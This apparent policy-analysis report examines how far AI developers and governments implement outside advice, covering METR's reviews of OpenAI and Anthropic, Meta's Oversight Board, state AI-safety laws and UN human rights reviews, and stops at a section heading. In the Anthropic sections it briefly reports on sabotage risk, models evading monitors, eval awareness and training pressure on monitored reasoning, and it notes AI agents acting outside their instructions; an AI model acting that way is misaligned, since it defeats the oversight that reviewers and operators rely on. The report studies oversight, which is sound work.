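| Type of recommendation | Urgent | Less urgent | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing out the model's abilities | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 5 of 7 |
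| Additional tests | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| Safeguards | none made | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Other information | 0 of 1 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| **Total** | **5 of 6 (83%)** | **3 of 11 (27%)** | **8 of 17 (47%)** |

Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives about a 1 in 20 chance of a gap this large between the urgent and less urgent recommendations if urgency made no difference. The test assumes that the recommendations were independent, but they competed for the same researchers' time. The urgent label may have helped OpenAI decide what to do first. OpenAI may also have already agreed about which requests mattered most, in which case it would have chosen them without the label.

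Most of the urgent requests needed little new work. Two asked OpenAI to explain its assumptions or criteria, two to report more results, one to double-check an existing test and one to improve the experiment.

METR also graded OpenAI generously in places. It had asked for one kind of chart for both the biological and the cyber tests, and counted the request as implemented although it found the chart for only one test in OpenAI's paper. Stricter grading would have given OpenAI seven out of 17.

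OpenAI counted nine of METR's recommendations as adopted, according to METR. The totals in the model card cover all the reviewers, who together made 22 recommendations. OpenAI says it acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent.

These totals are inconsistent with METR's. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations from the 22 leaves five for the other reviewers, but subtracting its six urgent ones from the 12 leaves six urgent ones, which is more than the five in total. The two organisations must have combined, excluded or labelled some recommendations differently. With only 17 recommendations, reclassifying one changes the rate by about six percentage points.

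The model card explains three of the 11 decisions not to act, all on urgent recommendations. OpenAI had already done part of one and expected little benefit from doing the rest. It thought that following the second would have removed a test that provided a unique safety signal, and that following the third would have revealed little. These are reasonable grounds for refusal if OpenAI was right about the benefits. OpenAI did not cite cost in any of the three explanations.

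### The request for clear thresholds

The urgent recommendation that OpenAI only partly met was about how it decides that a model is dangerous. Under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI judges whether a model has reached "High" capability in areas such as biology. METR asked OpenAI to give clear criteria for that judgment and justify them, including the use of one particular biology test.

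That test mattered because an earlier OpenAI model, close to the High threshold, had outperformed experts on the other three biology tests. Whether a model counted as High could therefore depend largely on that one result.

OpenAI explained why it found the test useful but did not publish the criteria. It told METR that it decides through "a holistic process" that takes account of test results, possible threats and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again after OpenAI published its paper, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical risks, but did not say what they were or how it had chosen them.

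METR classified the recommendation as partially addressed, but the model card lists clarified criteria among the changes OpenAI had made. This probably explains why METR counted eight and OpenAI counted nine.

Publishing the thresholds would have taken little time or money if they already existed. But outsiders could then have pointed out when a model crossed one, which would have made it harder for OpenAI to release the model or quietly change the rule. Of the six urgent requests, this one would probably have limited OpenAI's freedom the most. Congress resisted cutting its own oversight committees for a similar reason.

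OpenAI could reply that fixed thresholds go out of date. METR accepts that they are hard to maintain when new tests appear, and suggests that companies update them regularly and share them with the public or reviewers before each round of testing. This would keep the thresholds current, but OpenAI would still give up some freedom.

### How much the gpt-oss review can show

OpenAI's rules excluded large requests, such as delaying the release or keeping the weights private, so the 47% covers only smaller ones. It therefore cannot be compared with the 43% for the NTSB's aviation recommendations, since the board was free to ask for new regulations. The review is more useful as a test of small requests. OpenAI carried out only about half of them, even though they had a named recipient, received written replies and involved limited work. A small request can still fail if the recipient doubts its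 value or has more pressing work.

METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says the process did not change its conclusions but led to one material edit. When discussing the request for clear thresholds, the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had not fully met, METR had compared an early draft of OpenAI's paper with the published version. OpenAI considers drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the comparison, so readers lost evidence about that recommendation.

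OpenAI's outside reviewers normally need written approval before they publish, according to contract excerpts in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The company says it checks for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and that it offers all reviewers payment that never depends on their findings, though some decline it. The approval requirement did not stop METR from publishing a lower count than OpenAI's.

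OpenAI says the recommendations strengthened its testing. It has not said whether they affected its conclusion that the modified model remained below High capability, or its decision to release the model. The recommendations improved some of the evidence, but we do not know whether they made anyone safer.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports repeatedly, so we can compare its recommendations with what it found in later reports. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the AI itself that could contribute to a catastrophe. They described the report as practice for possible future obligations under Anthropic's own safety policy.

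In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed that the sabotage risk was low but disputed parts of Anthropic's argument. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. After revisions, the review listed nine minor and three significant issues, some of them new, so more than half of the original 23 no longer appeared.

One correction by Anthropic is unusually good evidence that a reviewer made a difference. Advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. The text becomes less reliable if training penalises a model for what it writes there. Anthropic first told METR that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on its models. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and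 revised parts of the report. We can be fairly confident that METR's question led to the correction, because Anthropic changed its answer only after METR asked.

The next review, of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, went similarly. METR sent Anthropic a draft on 25 February 2026 and received a revised report six days later. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists two significant and six minor issues that METR removed because of the revisions.

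These counts measure improvements to a document. Anthropic could resolve an issue by adding an explanation or withdrawing a claim, without changing how it trained or monitored its models. METR also dropped or downgraded some issues because of private information from Anthropic that readers cannot check.

### Edits were faster than experiments

METR's first review also recommended new tests and measurements for future reports. METR noted several of the same gaps when it reviewed Opus 4.6 less than five months later.

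| METR's recommendation in October 2025 | What METR found in March 2026 |
|---|---|
| Develop ways to set an upper limit on what more capable models can do | "Very limited evidence" on the limits of the model's autonomous abilities |
| Make more predictions about models' performance in advance | Few predictions about long tasks that a test could disprove |
| Test whether models can tell an evaluation from real use | No in-depth analysis of how this awareness affected the results |
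| Study whether models can evade monitors while committing sabotage | Limited evidence, without the strongest testing methods |

Anthropic revised its text within days but had not filled these gaps in its evidence after five months. This fits the general pattern that smaller requests are implemented more often. But that is a short time for new research, and a new model may require new tests, so the table does not show that Anthropic ignored the advice.

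Anthropic also did not make at least one easy edit. Its 2025 report said its assessment applied only if no other major AI developer was using Claude at scale. METR wanted the 2026 report to include this condition too, and still listed its absence as a significant issue after the revision. As with OpenAI's thresholds, the amount of work is a poor measure of what the company would have given up. Adding the condition would have taken one sentence, but it would have given outsiders a clear reason to call the assessment out of date if a competitor started using Claude widely.

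Among other recommendations in March 2026, METR advised Anthropic to make a larger operational change by expanding its monitoring of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, from 10% to closer to 100%. Of METR's requests to Anthropic, this is among the easiest to track, because Anthropic could publish the current percentage.

METR also wanted better evidence than a staff survey. Anthropic had reported that none of 16 employees thought Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Five had originally said this was likely or already possible, then changed their answers after Anthropic followed up. METR worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

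METR (2026) discussed the survey again in May, when it reviewed a broader Anthropic risk report. METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low, but said the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this. Anthropic had also counted one missing survey answer as a "no". Anthropic's report dates from February, before METR published its March advice, so using a survey again did not necessarily mean that Anthropic had rejected that advice.

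METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a second version of the May review, takes account of the corrections METR expected Anthropic to make and drops the complaint about how Anthropic had presented the evidence. METR therefore credited Anthropic for changes it had accepted but not yet published, although METR promised a further review if the final text differed in ways that affected its opinion.

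METR had recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers, and other measures that would give earlier warning of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report included at least one such measure. Anthropic may have been following METR's advice, or it may have planned the measure anyway.

### Vetoes and redactions

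Anthropic's early agreements with METR let Anthropic block publication of a review. In METR's separate pilot with several companies, any participant could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. These terms could create a selection effect, because a company could block a harsh review or withdraw before METR published one. Unlike mandatory audits, voluntary reviews also leave out companies that never agree to take part.

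Anthropic did not use its veto on the published reviews, and its early redactions were limited. In 2025 METR judged all of those redactions justified on balance and said Anthropic had made no changes to the review. In March 2026 Anthropic removed five passages from its own report. METR thought one was mislabeled and that Anthropic could have published part of another with little downside. METR also reworded one minor point in its review to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

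In that March review, METR said it wanted companies to be able to require redactions but not to have a general veto over publication. METR got these terms from Anthropic in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. A Ukrainian news report by Dmytro Sizov (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the company cannot veto publication and can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

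This was a larger concession than editing a report because Anthropic gave up real control. Public attention may have helped. Sizov notes that people had been finding AI agents acting outside their instructions every week or two since late August, which increased calls for independent checks. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators. But it had already worked with METR for a year, and growing trust could also have led to the new terms.

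*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) still fell under the old terms because METR had agreed to do it before the announcement. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing. There may have been little to remove, since the review was fairly brief and relied only on the internal version of the August risk report.

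Anthropic removed much more from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

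The assessment also let METR disagree publicly with Anthropic on an important point. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's public August report said AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic thought it plausible that the speedup exceeded a factor of two, although its central estimate was slightly lower. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Without the private version, METR would have struggled to discover that the public wording hid some of Anthropic's uncertainty.

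### Meta's Oversight Board

The social media company Meta has had a permanent outside reviewer for longer than any AI developer discussed here. Its Oversight Board, which began work in 2020, hears appeals about posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The board's binding power covers the decisions that burden Meta least. According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, Meta must obey the board's ruling on whether a post stays up, but can reject its recommendations for changing the rules that apply to billions of users.

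Meta must reply to the Oversight Board's recommendations, and both organisations publish what happens to them. The Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts more than 300 recommendations since January 2021, with "implementation or progress" on 74%. That figure includes work Meta had not finished, so it isn't an implementation rate. If unfinished work were also counted for OpenAI, its result on METR's recommendations would rise from 47% to 53%, but OpenAI had only weeks to act, while Meta had up to four years.

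The Oversight Board itself checks whether Meta has implemented its recommendations. Its data team designed the tracking method, according to *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections*, and Meta has to provide proof before the board counts a recommendation as implemented. The board's figures therefore score a 2 for follow-up tracking. GAO and the NTSB also judge responses to their own recommendations, and all three have some interest in showing that people follow their advice.

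Meta's figures are more recent but come from the company itself. It had replied to 326 recommendations by 31 December 2025, according to Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*. The appendix that Meta published with the report groups 89 of them by status:

| Type of recommendation | Complete | In progress | Long term | No further updates | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 16 |
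| Policy | 6 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 43 |
| Enforcement | 7 | 13 | 9 | 1 | 30 |
| **All** | **21** | **49** | **17** | **2** | **89** |

Only 24% of these 89 recommendations were complete, but Meta's overall implementation rate is probably higher. The list omits the other 237 recommendations, most likely because Meta had completed or closed them in earlier reports. So neither 74% nor 24% is the share of the board's recommendations that Meta has implemented.

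Meta had completed half of the listed transparency recommendations but only 14% of those on policy. Caygill found a similar difference in the British government's replies to committees. The Meta figures are weaker evidence because we do not know how many recommendations of each type had already been removed from the list.

Turner also reports that the board advised Meta to tell users more clearly when it removed their posts because a government had reported them as illegal. Meta made the notices more specific, and over a year the rate at which it notified users rose by 9% on Facebook and 16% on Instagram. The figures come from Meta, but unlike a count of completed recommendations, they show whether users received more notices.

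## From expert report to state law: California, New York and Illinois

METR can only advise AI companies, but state legislators can turn similar advice into legal duties. Since 2025, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models. Lawmakers published several versions of their bills, so we can see which proposals they dropped. In California, the link between an expert report and a law is also unusually direct. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a demanding bill in September 2024, asked experts for advice, and signed a much milder bill exactly a year after the veto.

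### The bill Newsom vetoed

State senator Scott Wiener introduced the first bill, SB 1047, in February 2024. It covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a measure of computing power. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) describes SB 1047's main requirements in its analysis of the later bill.

Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write safety protocols, protect the model against intruders and make sure it could shut the model down. The bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. Developers would have had to hire independent auditors, and a new state board would have set auditing standards and updated the rules on which models the law covered. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to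 train such a model.

According to a legal summary by Bustamante, Wiener removed a proposed Frontier Model Division and a penalty for perjury from the bill in August 2024, after advice from industry. The Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored where and how people used a model, so strict standards would apply even to basic functions. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

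Business opposition may have mattered too. CalChamber (2024), the state's chamber of commerce, thanked Newsom for the veto and said the bill would have stifled innovation. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that on the day of the veto, Newsom also announced he had enlisted AI experts to help the state.

### What the experts recommended

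The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and released the final version in June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) set out eight principles and took no position on any bill.

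The experts noted that developers know the most about their models but disclose little. In an index they cited, major developers scored an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about their models' effects once in use. More disclosure would help, but developers do not fully understand the technology, and they have a commercial interest in the results. The experts therefore wanted independent outsiders to check companies' claims, an approach they called "trust but verify".

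Most of this advice scores 0 for specificity on the scale in the first section. For example, the experts wrote that policymakers "may consider" broader protections for whistleblowers. The report also scores 0 for a named addressee because the experts addressed policymakers in general, although Newsom had requested the report.

Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener, less than four months after the report appeared. The table compares the two.

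| Subject | Expert report | SB 53 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety practices | Developers should disclose risks, safeguards, security and testing | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments for each new model | Enacted |
| Data sources and effects in use | Developers should disclose more about both | No requirement | Left out |
| Incident reports | Require developers to report a narrow set of harms, and let users report too | Developers must report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may also report | Enacted |
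| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting people who report dangers that break no law | Protects reports of catastrophic dangers, but only from employees responsible for managing such risks | Partly enacted |
| Third-party assessment | Essential for understanding the risks | Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but need not use any | Weakened |
| Independent researchers | Protect them from bans and legal action for testing models | No requirement | Left out |
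| Companies covered | Avoid thresholds based on company size, or on computing power alone | Computing power, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the main duties | Largely contrary to the advice |

Legislators clearly used the report. They wrote in the law, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), that the experts had recommended "sound principles", and several of the law's opening findings closely follow the report's wording. The experts had named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information sharing as key ways to increase transparency. The matching finding repeats that sentence but leaves out third-party evaluations.

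That omission fits the bill's history. An earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but Wiener dropped them in the last weeks before the final vote. The committee's analysis lists this among the changes that addressed "opposition concerns". The same round of changes removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, although the experts had only asked whether to include them.

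Supporters and critics of SB 53 both quoted the experts. Anthropic told legislators that the bill put the experts' "trust but verify" approach into practice. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups cited the warning about company-size thresholds, arguing that small companies could also build dangerous models. The advice was general enough that legislators could choose which parts to follow.

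### What fell away between the two bills

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting models down | Developers must be able to do it | No requirement |
| Releasing dangerous models | Banned | No ban, but large developers must follow their own frameworks |
| Independent audits | Required | Not required |
| State oversight | New board with power to make rules | Existing agencies receive reports and suggest changes |
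| Computing companies | Must check certain customers | No requirement |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million per violation |
| Public computing cluster for research | Planned | Planned |

The maximum fine for a first offence fell from $10 million to $1 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. The law defines large developers as those with annual revenue above $500 million, so the lower fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

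Newsom's stated objections poorly explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. SB 53 still uses the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and limits its main duties to even fewer companies. Its requirements depend no more than SB 1047's did on where people use a model. The obvious difference is that SB 53 requires much less of developers. Newsom could reply that a narrow scope matters less in a law about disclosure, and that he now had the expert evidence he had wanted. The experts had also found that evidence of risk had grown since the veto. For example, OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats.

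SB 53 makes some of the companies' earlier promises enforceable. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, while the promises made in Seoul carried no fines. A developer can still weaken its framework, but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues had found companies making such changes without clearly explaining them.

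### New York follows California

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it.

Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who sponsored the act, originally wanted developers to write a safety plan, have a third party review it, protect employees who raised concerns and disclose major incidents. Legislators removed the outside review and the whistleblower protections before passing the bill. MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025) mentions concerns about the cost and effectiveness of audits. Bores said labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section would have protected.

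NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the loss of the audits to months of negotiations with heavy industry influence. Industry may well have played a part, but the audits had been removed before Hochul began negotiating over the bill. Legislators passed the weakened version only days before the Californian experts published their final report in favour of independent assessment. But the draft had been public since March, so the experts' support was not enough to save the audits.

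New York's governor can agree to sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it afterwards. Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act unless they replaced its whole text with that of California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025) cited a person familiar with the talks, who said her draft removed a duty to report security incidents and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk.

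City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) describes how legislators won back some of what the draft had removed. Under the final law, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also pay for a new office in the state's financial regulator, which can write further rules. But legislators did not recover the ban on dangerous releases, and the maximum fines fell by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027.

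In her signing memo, Hochul complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). This is rare direct evidence that vague wording can reduce support for a proposal. The bill's phrase "unreasonable risk" was open to dispute, but vagueness can't explain why the fines were lowered, because the original bill stated the amounts exactly.

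### Why Illinois kept its audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the first state law to make AI developers pay for independent audits every year. Most of its other requirements resemble those in California's and New York's laws.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
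| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| AI whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yearly independent audits | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The Illinois law also sets requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and publication of their reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Auditors will check whether a developer follows its own framework, but not whether the framework is good enough. Scott Wisor, an advocate who helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could follow its framework exactly and still release something risky (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Auditors will also struggle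 with frameworks that state only what a company "may" do, a common weakness in those that Stelling and colleagues examined.

The limited scope and delayed start do not explain why Illinois adopted audits and California did not, although they probably made the Illinois audits easier to accept. The audits that Wiener dropped from SB 53 were also meant to check compliance, and they would have started two years later than those in Illinois.

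Support from the companies is a better explanation. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois bill. In California, Anthropic had supported SB 53, but the Assembly committee's analysis lists OpenAI as neither a supporter nor an opponent. Trade groups objected to both bills. TechNet, which represents technology executives, told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective" judgments without national standards. But lawmakers could answer that two leading developers were willing to accept the audits. The Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, and only five senators voted against it.

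The companies may have agreed to SB 315 partly because it added little besides an audit requirement. By 2026, developers already had to comply in California with most of the new duties that SB 53 had introduced. OpenAI also wanted consistent rules, and one of its representatives told Illinois senators in April that aligned state laws could help set a national direction. OpenAI and Anthropic had already let outsiders review some of their safety work, so a compulsory audit may have been a smaller change for them than for some competitors.

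The dangers had also become easier to illustrate. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the Illinois House, cited an AI-assisted attack on a water utility and Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public because of its hacking ability. Company support and public concern both increased between the two bills, so these cases cannot show which mattered more. No developer has yet had to undergo an audit under the Illinois law, and its effect on safety is unknown.

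### Did the experts make the difference?

The California report probably helped SB 53 become law, but it was not the source of the bill's main ideas. The earlier SB 1047 had included safety protocols, audits and whistleblower protections, and Anthropic told legislators that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other developers already followed. The idea for the Illinois audits did not come from the report either, because the report mentions that Illinois and New York were already considering bills with yearly audits.

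The report may have mattered more because Newsom had asked for it. The California Senate's support had hardly changed since SB 1047, and it passed the final version of SB 53 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom was the one who had to change his mind. The Office of the Governor of California (2025) called the report "groundbreaking" on the day it appeared, so it would have been awkward for him to reject a bill that followed its main themes.

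Tama likewise found that commissions did better when the executive branch created them, and the same selection effect may apply here. Newsom had said in 2024 that he wanted safeguards, so he might have signed a bill as mild as SB 53 without any report. Records of what his office told Wiener before June 2025 could help show whether he would have.

The experts may also have recommended what they thought Newsom would accept. Their eight principles did not include a shutdown requirement, a ban on dangerous releases or a new regulator, all of which had been in SB 1047. But they also gave advice that California did not fully follow. They called for third-party assessment and legal protection for independent researchers, and warned against using company size as a threshold. Their list of changes to the March draft consists mostly of additions, such as new evidence of risk, and mentions no withdrawn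 recommendations, though they could have left out more ambitious proposals before publishing the draft.

Public attention does not explain California's change of course well. MultiState reports that SB 1047 drew high-profile press coverage and major lobbying campaigns, but the bill failed. Attention may have mobilised its opponents as much as its supporters. Researchers could properly test whether attention matters by counting news stories in the month before each governor's decision.

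Polling evidence is even weaker. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) claims strong backing for SB 1047, but the group co-sponsored the bill. The experts cited a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. The survey took place before Wiener introduced either bill, so it cannot show whether opinion changed between the veto and the signing of SB 53.

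Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must send the legislature any recommended changes to the law every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and legislators will be free to decline them. SB 1047 would have let a new board change which models the law covered, and an earlier version of SB 53 gave the attorney general a similar power.

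## What the cases show about the four predictors

The California experts gave vague advice to policymakers in general, and part of it became law within four months. METR gave OpenAI precise recommendations that the company could carry out alone, and about half of them were not implemented. These two cases alone would suggest that specificity and a named addressee do not matter. The table compares them with the other six, using one of the clearer counts for each.

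| Who advised whom | Specificity | Named addressee | Tracking | Salience | Share implemented | Whose count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB to aviation bodies, 2015–2019 | Exact action, no deadline | Usually the FAA | Public, with NTSB grades | Usually low | 43% after 5–10 years | Roggow, from NTSB grades |
| Inquiries to Australian governments on child protection | Mixed | Federal, state and territory governments | Mixed | Mixed | 48% in full | Researchers working for a royal commission |
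| Committees to the UK government | Mixed | Central government | Rare | Not measured | 39% accepted at least in part | Caygill |
| 9/11 Commission to the president and Congress | Mixed | Mixed | Former commissioners' report card | Very high | 32% graded B-minus or better after 17 months | The former commissioners |
| GAO to federal agencies on AI | Usually exact | 19 agencies | Public, with GAO checks | High | 11% after 19 months | GAO |
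| AI companies' promises to the White House | Mostly vague | Each signatory | None | High | 53% of indicators met | Wang and colleagues |
| METR to OpenAI | Exact, with an implied deadline | OpenAI | One round of replies | Specialist | 47% within weeks | METR |
| Experts to California policymakers | Vague | "Policymakers" | None | Considerable | 2 of 7 subjects fully enacted | Comparison of the report with SB 53 |

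These percentages cannot be ranked, because they cover requests of different sizes over different periods, and the British one measures only what ministers said they would do. Even studies of the same kind of body can produce very different figures. *An Assessment of Post-Legislative Scrutiny Recommendations in the UK Parliament* cites research by Hawes (1993) in which the government accepted 60% of select committees' recommendations on the environment. Comparisons within a single case are more useful, because the person counting and the definition of success stay the same. Research from other fields that separates one predictor from the rest is also more useful.

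### Specificity

A precise recommendation tells officials what to do and lets outsiders check whether they have done it. Among the eight cases, the best evidence that precision helps is Biden's executive order on AI, which assigned clear tasks and was implemented much more fully than Trump's earlier orders. But under those earlier measures, agencies had verifiably met almost the same share of requirements with deadlines as of those without.

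The United Nations' Universal Periodic Review (UPR) provides a much larger body of evidence. Governments take turns examining one another's human rights records and making recommendations. The government under review accepts some and "notes" the others, which in practice means declining them. Governments made about 57,000 recommendations in the first two rounds, according to *The Butterfly Effect* (2016) by UPR Info, a Geneva organisation that follows the process.

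UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014) gives results for 165 countries, two and a half years after their first reviews. UPR Info asked governments, campaign groups, national human rights bodies and UN agencies what had happened, and received comments on 11,527 of 20,452 recommendations. It sorted the recommendations by their verbs, using a scale developed by the political scientist Edward McMahon.

| Action requested | Example | Fully implemented | Partly implemented | Not implemented |
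|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Seek international assistance | 33% | 20% | 23% |
| Continue | Keep making progress against torture | 30% | 34% | 31% |
| Consider | Consider alternatives to detaining migrants | 26% | 21% | 48% |
| General | Take further steps on access to education | 16% | 36% | 45% |
| Specific | Commute all death sentences | 13% | 22% | 62% |

UPR Info could not assess the remaining recommendations. Most of the comments came from campaign groups, which tend to judge governments harshly.

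Governments had at least partly implemented 35% of the specific recommendations and 52% of the general ones. Only three points of that 17-point gap come from full implementation, which makes it weaker evidence against specificity than it first appears. UPR Info points out that almost any step can pass for progress on a vague recommendation, so part of the gap probably comes from more generous scoring of the general ones.

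McMahon's scale also mixes precision with difficulty. A request to commute every death sentence is both precise and very large, whereas a government asked to "continue" doesn't have to change its policy. UPR Info says that specific recommendations are usually the hardest to implement.

Researchers disagree about whether governments are less willing to accept specific recommendations. *State Practice at the Universal Periodic Review* (2026) reports that governments accepted about three-quarters of all recommendations in each of the first three rounds, but consistently a smaller share of the specific ones. OpenGlobalRights' *Putting universality into the Universal Periodic Review* reports an analysis by CESR, a group that campaigns for economic and social rights, which found that governments were no less likely to accept specific recommendations.

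CESR's researchers re-coded their sample, so they may have distinguished general from specific recommendations differently. The requests they were most interested in may also have required little spending. Only 4% of recommendations on economic, social and cultural rights urged governments to commit resources, and governments in most regions accepted 80–90% of recommendations on these rights.

Supporters of precise wording could reply that governments refuse more specific recommendations but carry out more of those they accept. The 2014 figures can partly test this. Governments had acted on 55% of the recommendations they accepted and 19% of those they noted. If acceptance were the only thing that separated general from specific recommendations, then for each type:

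share acted on = (55% × share accepted) + (19% × share noted)

It is unlikely that governments carried out specific recommendations more reliably than general ones after accepting them. To produce the observed 52% and 35%, governments would have had to accept about 92% of general recommendations and 44% of specific ones, and the gap would have to be even wider for specific recommendations to do better once accepted. But a 92–44 split would already account for roughly all 2,464 refusals in the data, leaving almost none for requests to "consider" something, which often concern controversial subjects.

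There is also a selection effect. *State Practice at the Universal Periodic Review* cites Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten's finding that relations between two states affect the strength of their recommendations to each other. If governments save their most specific demands for rivals, some refusals may be reactions to the sender rather than to the demand itself.

These studies don't show that precise wording does harm, because they compared different requests. To test that, researchers would have to send vague and exact versions of the same request to similar recipients. The evidence does show that precision makes failure easier to see, which is a good reason to want it even if it doesn't raise the implementation rate.

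### A named addressee

If a recommendation doesn't say who should act, each possible recipient can leave it to the others. Trump's 2019 order left unclear which agencies had to plan how they would regulate AI, and most of the agencies it probably covered did not publish even a five-question template. Among the eight cases, this is the clearest sign that even a small request can fail when it doesn't name who should carry it out.

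Naming a recipient helps less if the recipient is waiting for somebody else, as agencies were when GAO told them to follow guidance that the White House had not issued. It also helps little if acting would hurt the recipient. Congress, for example, had full authority to cut the number of committees overseeing homeland security but never did.

The UPR shows the same limit on a larger scale. Every recommendation goes to one national government, which usually has more power to act than anyone else in the country. Yet UPR Info found that governments had at least partly implemented 61 of 78 recommendations on HIV and AIDS, and had not implemented 46 of 51 on freedom of movement. Recommendations on press freedom and freedom of association also had low implementation rates. UPR Info suggests that these subjects involve control over the population, which centralised governments are reluctant to give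 up. Outside help may explain some of the successes, since specialised UN agencies support governments on many of the subjects with the highest implementation rates.

Making a named individual responsible for a recommendation might help get it implemented more than naming only the organisation. In Kosovo, municipalities had not implemented 33% of 586 audit recommendations at all in 2018, according to ideas42's *Strengthening government performance and accountability*. ideas42, which applies behavioural science to public policy, proposed giving each recommendation an individual owner, but described this as a preliminary idea that still needed testing.

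Naming a capable body probably helps less than it appears to, because small tasks are more likely to fall within one body's powers and are also easier to carry out.

### Follow-up tracking

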